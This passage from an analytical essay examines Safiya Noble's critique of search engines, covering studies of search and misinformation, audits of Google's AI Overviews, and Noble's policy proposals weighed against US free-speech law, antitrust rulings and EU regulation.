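The best evidence on searching and belief comes from five experiments on Americans by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, about 3,000 people judged recent news articles, and the researchers encouraged a random half to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. People encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to false. The effect was about as large when people judged articles months after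 publication, and for articles about Covid-19.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned, and the effect was 10.7 points. It appeared among people who got a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who got only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues do not treat this comparison as proof of cause, because the search results depended partly on what each person typed. One article warned of an "engineered famine", and 63 per cent of queries containing that phrase brought up an unreliable site, compared with none of those containing "famine" alone, as the data-void theory predicts.

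These experiments support Noble's claim that people take search results as confirmation without the context to judge them. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, so the experiments do not show that search favours falsehood in general. They also did not measure racial attitudes or whether beliefs lasted.

A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect, with 104 people rating misleading videos as less credible after searching than before. How people search may explain the difference. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed 765 queries from Aslett's fifth experiment and found that people who ended up believing a false article had borrowed more words from its headline and tried fewer queries. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi similarly told the US Senate in 2019 that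 people's search phrases already reflect their biases when they reach Google, which users trust as neutral. Roof's choice of words fits this pattern.

The experiments gave people false articles to check, so they cannot show how often ordinary searches lead to bad sources. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature* in 2023, recorded the results volunteers saw. A browser extension saved about 105,000 results pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020. For the average participant, 2.05 per cent of pages in 2018 and 0.72 per cent in 2020 contained an unreliable news site. Strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats, but Google did not show them more of it.

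This is strong evidence against the filter bubble as an explanation for most users, and it suggests that people's own choices matter more than Google's ranking. It is weaker evidence about Roof, because a few people who search for extremist phrases may not show up in an average, and the study counted only news sites.

### Errors in AI Overviews

AI Overviews alter Noble's argument because they add a written explanation where she complained that context was missing. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. They got an overview for 13.7 per cent of all queries and 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted 4.1 per cent of the claims and did not mention another 7.0 per cent. An unsupported claim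 can still be true, so these figures do not show how many claims were false.

The cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary first-page results, which is evidence against the idea that Google's newer system spreads worse sources. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion with a cruder measure of credibility. Google also showed fewer overviews on political topics, so a search like Roof's might not produce one.

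Health searches look worse. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. A featured snippet is a passage that Google lifts from a single website. When a results page had both a snippet and an AI overview, the two were inconsistent in 33 per cent of cases. Most of the overviews in that audit also left out basic medical safeguards, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical overviews.

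Machine-written answers can also fill a data void with made-up information. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a test with "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. An older search engine would have had little to return, but two AI search products, Perplexity and Arc, gave confident explanations with bogus references.

AI search summaries can change opinions. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four disputed health topics. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in its direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a page without one. Summaries at the top of the page affected attitudes more than those in the middle, but they had no stronger effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. This supports Noble's view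 that prominence and an impartial appearance influence people, at least immediately after they read.

None of these studies followed anyone from a search to a lasting racist belief. Google could test for this by randomly giving some consenting users better sources or a warning when they search for known extremist phrases, and letting independent researchers survey all the consenting users for months afterwards. Researchers could also use the disappearance of the warning banners as a rougher test if Google released records of what people did after the affected searches, although Robertson, Williams and colleagues found only 375 such queries. Murders like Roof's are too rare for either method to detect an effect on them, so researchers could establish at most whether search results change racial beliefs.

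## What Noble asked for, and the objections

Noble counts misrepresentation as a harm in itself, so her proposals do not depend on proof that search changes racial beliefs. The proposals changed between 2012 and 2020, and she does not rank them in any single article.

### From fairer rankings to reparation

In *Bitch*, Noble suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might ask what values search engines attach to keywords such as "black girls" and "Latinas", and whether a disclaimer is enough to excuse a company. She thought people who feel harmed by the top results should get a hearing. She also wanted "more sophisticated and thoughtful rankings" that account for past discrimination, and more money for schools and libraries.

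The FTC did not take this up. It was investigating whether Google favoured its own services over competitors' services. In January 2013 it closed that part of the inquiry without charges, concluding that Google could plausibly defend its changes as improvements for users.

Noble also wrote, in the *Chronicle*, that it was time to hold platforms accountable and "perhaps even imagine alternatives", such as regulation of search engines. She mentioned regulation only briefly and did not say what a regulator would examine or what it could order.

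The 2018 *Time* extract calls for software engineers to learn the histories of marginalised people "at a minimum", and to work beside people rigorously trained in the humanities and social sciences. Noble complains there that technology companies have no jobs that require a degree in subjects such as Black studies or gender studies. The 2020 *OneZero* extract repeats this call from the book. A reviewer for the *Financial Times* doubted that hiring humanities graduates would do much and suspected that more diverse leadership would do more, since a Black executive is more likely to defend Black users when their interests conflict with profits. That is plausible, but neither the *Time* extract nor the reviewer cites a product that either change improved.

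The *Wired* extract, also from 2018, argues for collective action rather than apps. Noble used its title as a line in a talk to technology workers, reported by the Los Angeles newspaper Our Weekly. She asked them to use their standing at their companies to build better systems, and to help break Google's monopoly by creating search engines that show a variety of views.

By July 2020 Noble's proposals had little to do with search. In *Noema*, she argues that technology companies rely on public roads, publicly funded research and public school graduates, avoid the taxes that pay for them, and then donate to causes they choose. She wants the taxes collected and spent on health care, housing, education and the arts, and says it is a good time to "reimagine regulation, restoration and reparation from Big Tech".

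Noble does not say who would receive reparation or how anyone would calculate it. She also blames "tax evasion", which is a crime, but in the next sentence says that the companies "avoided" the tax, which is usually legal. If they avoided it legally, enforcement will not recover the money and Congress would have to change the tax code. The $155.3 billion she cites comes to about $15.5 billion a year, a little more than American public libraries spend. But libraries and schools get most of their money from state and local governments, so higher federal tax receipts would not reach them unless Congress also passed a spending law. The nearest American attempt at her idea is Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising, which helps fund the state's schools. Technology companies have challenged the tax in court.

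### Whether to improve Google or replace it

In a July 2018 interview with Dawson and McLeod for the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Noble seemed to give up on improving Google. "I think it's disingenuous to ask advertisers to change their business practices," she said, or to expect them to behave like public-interest information services. She wanted taxpayers to fund alternatives. She had been looking for money and for partners among university librarians and at the Library of Congress to develop "public interest search", in which librarians would help curate what people find. Two months earlier, she had told Herold that teachers would never send students to a catalogue of advertisements as a scholarly source, yet regularly sent them to Google.

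This is hard to reconcile with the *Bitch* article, since rankings that account for discrimination are what a public-interest service would offer. It is also hard to reconcile with her remark, in the same interview, that Google had "quietly resolved" some of her criticisms, because if Google changes results after criticism, there is some point in asking it to.

The two positions are compatible if Google owes the public only a minimum. The law forbids a food company to sell contaminated food without making it responsible for public health. In the same way, the law could forbid Google to answer a child's search for "black girls" with pornography, while a publicly funded search engine took on the work of representing people well. Noble comes close to this when she calls a strong public sphere "a counterweight to what private industry will do", and objects that Congress was calling for regulation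 while cutting funds for libraries, public media and research. This compromise rules out her larger demand of 2012, that commercial search engines should themselves rank results with the history of discrimination in mind. That demand makes more sense as a requirement for the public engine.

Noble gives no budget for such an engine. The closest project is probably the Open Web Index, which 14 European research institutions began building in 2022 with €8.5 million from the European Union. Google's parent company took in about that much every 15 minutes in 2024. A public engine would not have to match Google at everything, though. Adams (2021), in *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, contrasts simple queries, such as when a soccer game starts, with questions that need context, such as why the Civil War was fought. Librarians could leave the simple queries to Google. Habit is a harder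 problem. The girl in Noble's classroom exercise opens Google, and a better engine won't help her unless somebody sends her to it.

### Rankings as protected speech

Any law dictating how Google ranks results would face an objection under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit by Search King, a company whose PageRank Google had lowered, because it regarded a PageRank as Google's opinion of a site's significance. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who said the Chinese search engine Baidu was hiding their writings from American users. The judge compared Baidu to a newspaper editor, who may favour some political views over others. If the Constitution protects a search engine that deliberately suppresses writing about democracy, it presumably protects one that ranks Black women's organisations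 too low by neglect. However, both rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative users, and Florida's definition of a platform was broad enough to include search engines. Like Noble, the states argued that private companies' rankings wronged a group and that government should correct them. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a company that selects and arranges other people's speech is engaged in expression, and that a state may not change that selection to suit its own idea of balance. On that reasoning, courts would very likely strike down an American law requiring rankings to account for discrimination.

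Noble could reply by citing Google's own statements. The company has denied that its image results express its opinions, yet Search King lost its case against Google because the court treated rankings as opinions. In *Bitch*, she had already objected that Google calls its results computer-generated and so not its fault. The majority in *Moody* also left open how the Constitution treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. The argument would be weaker in court than in public debate, because Google does apply standards, against spam for instance, and the law protects an editor who prints letters without agreeing with them.

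Two narrower measures have better prospects. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so it could regulate what a search company says about the neutrality of its results without changing how they are ranked. This fits Noble's question about disclaimers, and she cites a 2005 Pew survey in which 64 per cent of respondents considered search engines fair and unbiased. The other measure is to protect children. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check their visitors' ages. The law exempts search engines that only link to such sites, but the ruling suggests that a state has more legal freedom to keep pornography from minors than to correct a stereotype.

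### Who would decide what is fair

A reader could accept all of Noble's evidence and still fear a regulator of search results. In August 2018, six months after her book came out, President Trump tweeted that Google had rigged the results for "Trump News" against him, and his economic adviser Larry Kudlow said the White House was "taking a look" at it. An agency that could correct the results for "black girls" might well have been able to change those for "Trump News" too, under officials Trump appointed.

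Accounting for discrimination also requires a view of what a fair page of results looks like. It is easy to prefer Black Girls Rock! to pornography, but a newspaper article about how harshly schools punish Black girls is harder to judge, because its purpose is to protest on their behalf and yet it associates them with trouble. The people harmed may also disagree with each other. When Google responded with a disclaimer to complaints about antisemitic results for "Jew", the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, said it was "extremely pleased" that the company had heard its concerns. Noble quotes this response but thought that such disclaimers were "not enough".

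Her *Chronicle* article implies the reply that Google's designers already make such decisions in secret. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving Google alone keeps the results neutral, but a weaker one to people who fear censorship, because a user who distrusts Google can try Bing, while a regulator's order could bind both. Public funding would also leave a search engine exposed to politics. In 2025 Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already set aside for public broadcasting, and a public search engine would depend on the same legislators.

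Noble quotes a simpler proposal from Veronica Arreola, who suggested on the *Ms.* magazine blog in 2010 that Google could put pornographic and violent results on the second page. This rule would avoid much of the difficulty, because it would treat every group alike and nobody would have to decide what Black girls are really like. It would have dealt with the worst examples in *Bitch*, but not with mugshots or the search that Dylann Roof described.

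### Monopoly rulings and European law

Of Noble's proposals, breaking Google's monopoly has made the most progress in American courts. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside it. Google had paid companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues on appeal that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it served their users best.

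Mehta's remedies are milder than the government wanted. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reports that the remedies last six years and require Google to give competitors access to some of what it has built. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed in February. They want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). When the department filed its final brief on 21 October, the court had not scheduled oral argument. Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as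 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

The ruling may help new search engines start, and a public one might qualify for Google's data if it could show that it intended to compete. But the case does not concern how Google represents people. More competition would not guarantee better results, since Bing has also offered racist search suggestions.

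The second monopoly ruling, in April 2025, is further from Noble's concerns because it covers the technology that websites use to sell advertising space, not the advertisements on Google's own results pages. On 2 September 2026 the judge ordered changes to that business but refused to break it up, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The Justice Department kept open the option of appealing the refusal, as Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports, and Google has filed its own appeal. A larger share of advertising revenue for publishers, if it comes, would help the newsrooms whose decline Noble laments in *Noema*, but neither ruling imposes a tax or provides money for libraries.

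European law comes much closer to what she asked of the FTC. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether its service creates serious risks. The listed risks include harm to human dignity, the right to non-discrimination, children's rights and public debate. The company must then reduce the risks it finds, if necessary by changing its algorithms, and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers can apply for its data, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These duties have applied to Google Search since 2023.

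The Act regulates search engines, as Noble suggested in 2017. It partly answers the fear of censorship, because officials review Google's procedures and do not rank pages themselves, but it has not satisfied American critics. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the law, from entering the country and accused him of promoting censorship. The Act lets Google write the first draft of its own risk assessment and does not require anyone to test particular searches. It also does not give people misrepresented by search results the kind of hearing Noble wanted, or provide money to public institutions.

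### Artificial intelligence in the articles

From the beginning, Noble described search as a use of artificial intelligence. In *Bitch* she wrote that search engines use "the artificial intelligence of computers" to decide what to retrieve and in what order. In a June 2017 post on her website, she predicted that AI would become a major human rights issue and compared its effects to redlining, the practice of denying loans or services by race. The *Time* extract ends by calling for public policy to protect people from "unregulated and unethical artificial intelligence". She does not define the term or list any protections there, but the sentence follows a remark about election misinformation on Google and Facebook, so she apparently had ranking systems in mind.

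The *Noema* article covers a wider range of systems. Noble writes that calls to defund the police must include "dismantling and outlawing" technologies that worsen racial and economic injustice, and she objects to predictive analytics, contact tracing and the surveillance of protesters. She compares the pandemic with the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People then accepted biometric checks in exchange for safety, she argues, but the systems were faulty and governments used them more invasively on people with brown skin. She expected the tools of 2020 to follow the same course. None of the articles mentions a risk of human extinction from AI.

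She cites no studies for these claims, but some evidence supports them. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, found that many facial recognition programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. The record on contact tracing is mixed. Singapore's government admitted in January 2021 that the police could use data from its tracing app in criminal investigations, after assuring users that only contact tracers would see it. But many American states used a design by Apple and Google that kept the record of contacts on each person's phone.

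Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only a personality profile to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and it restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. These rules meet part of what Noble asked for in *Noema*, at least in Europe. They do not cover search, because the Act does not class the ranking of web pages as a banned or high-risk use.
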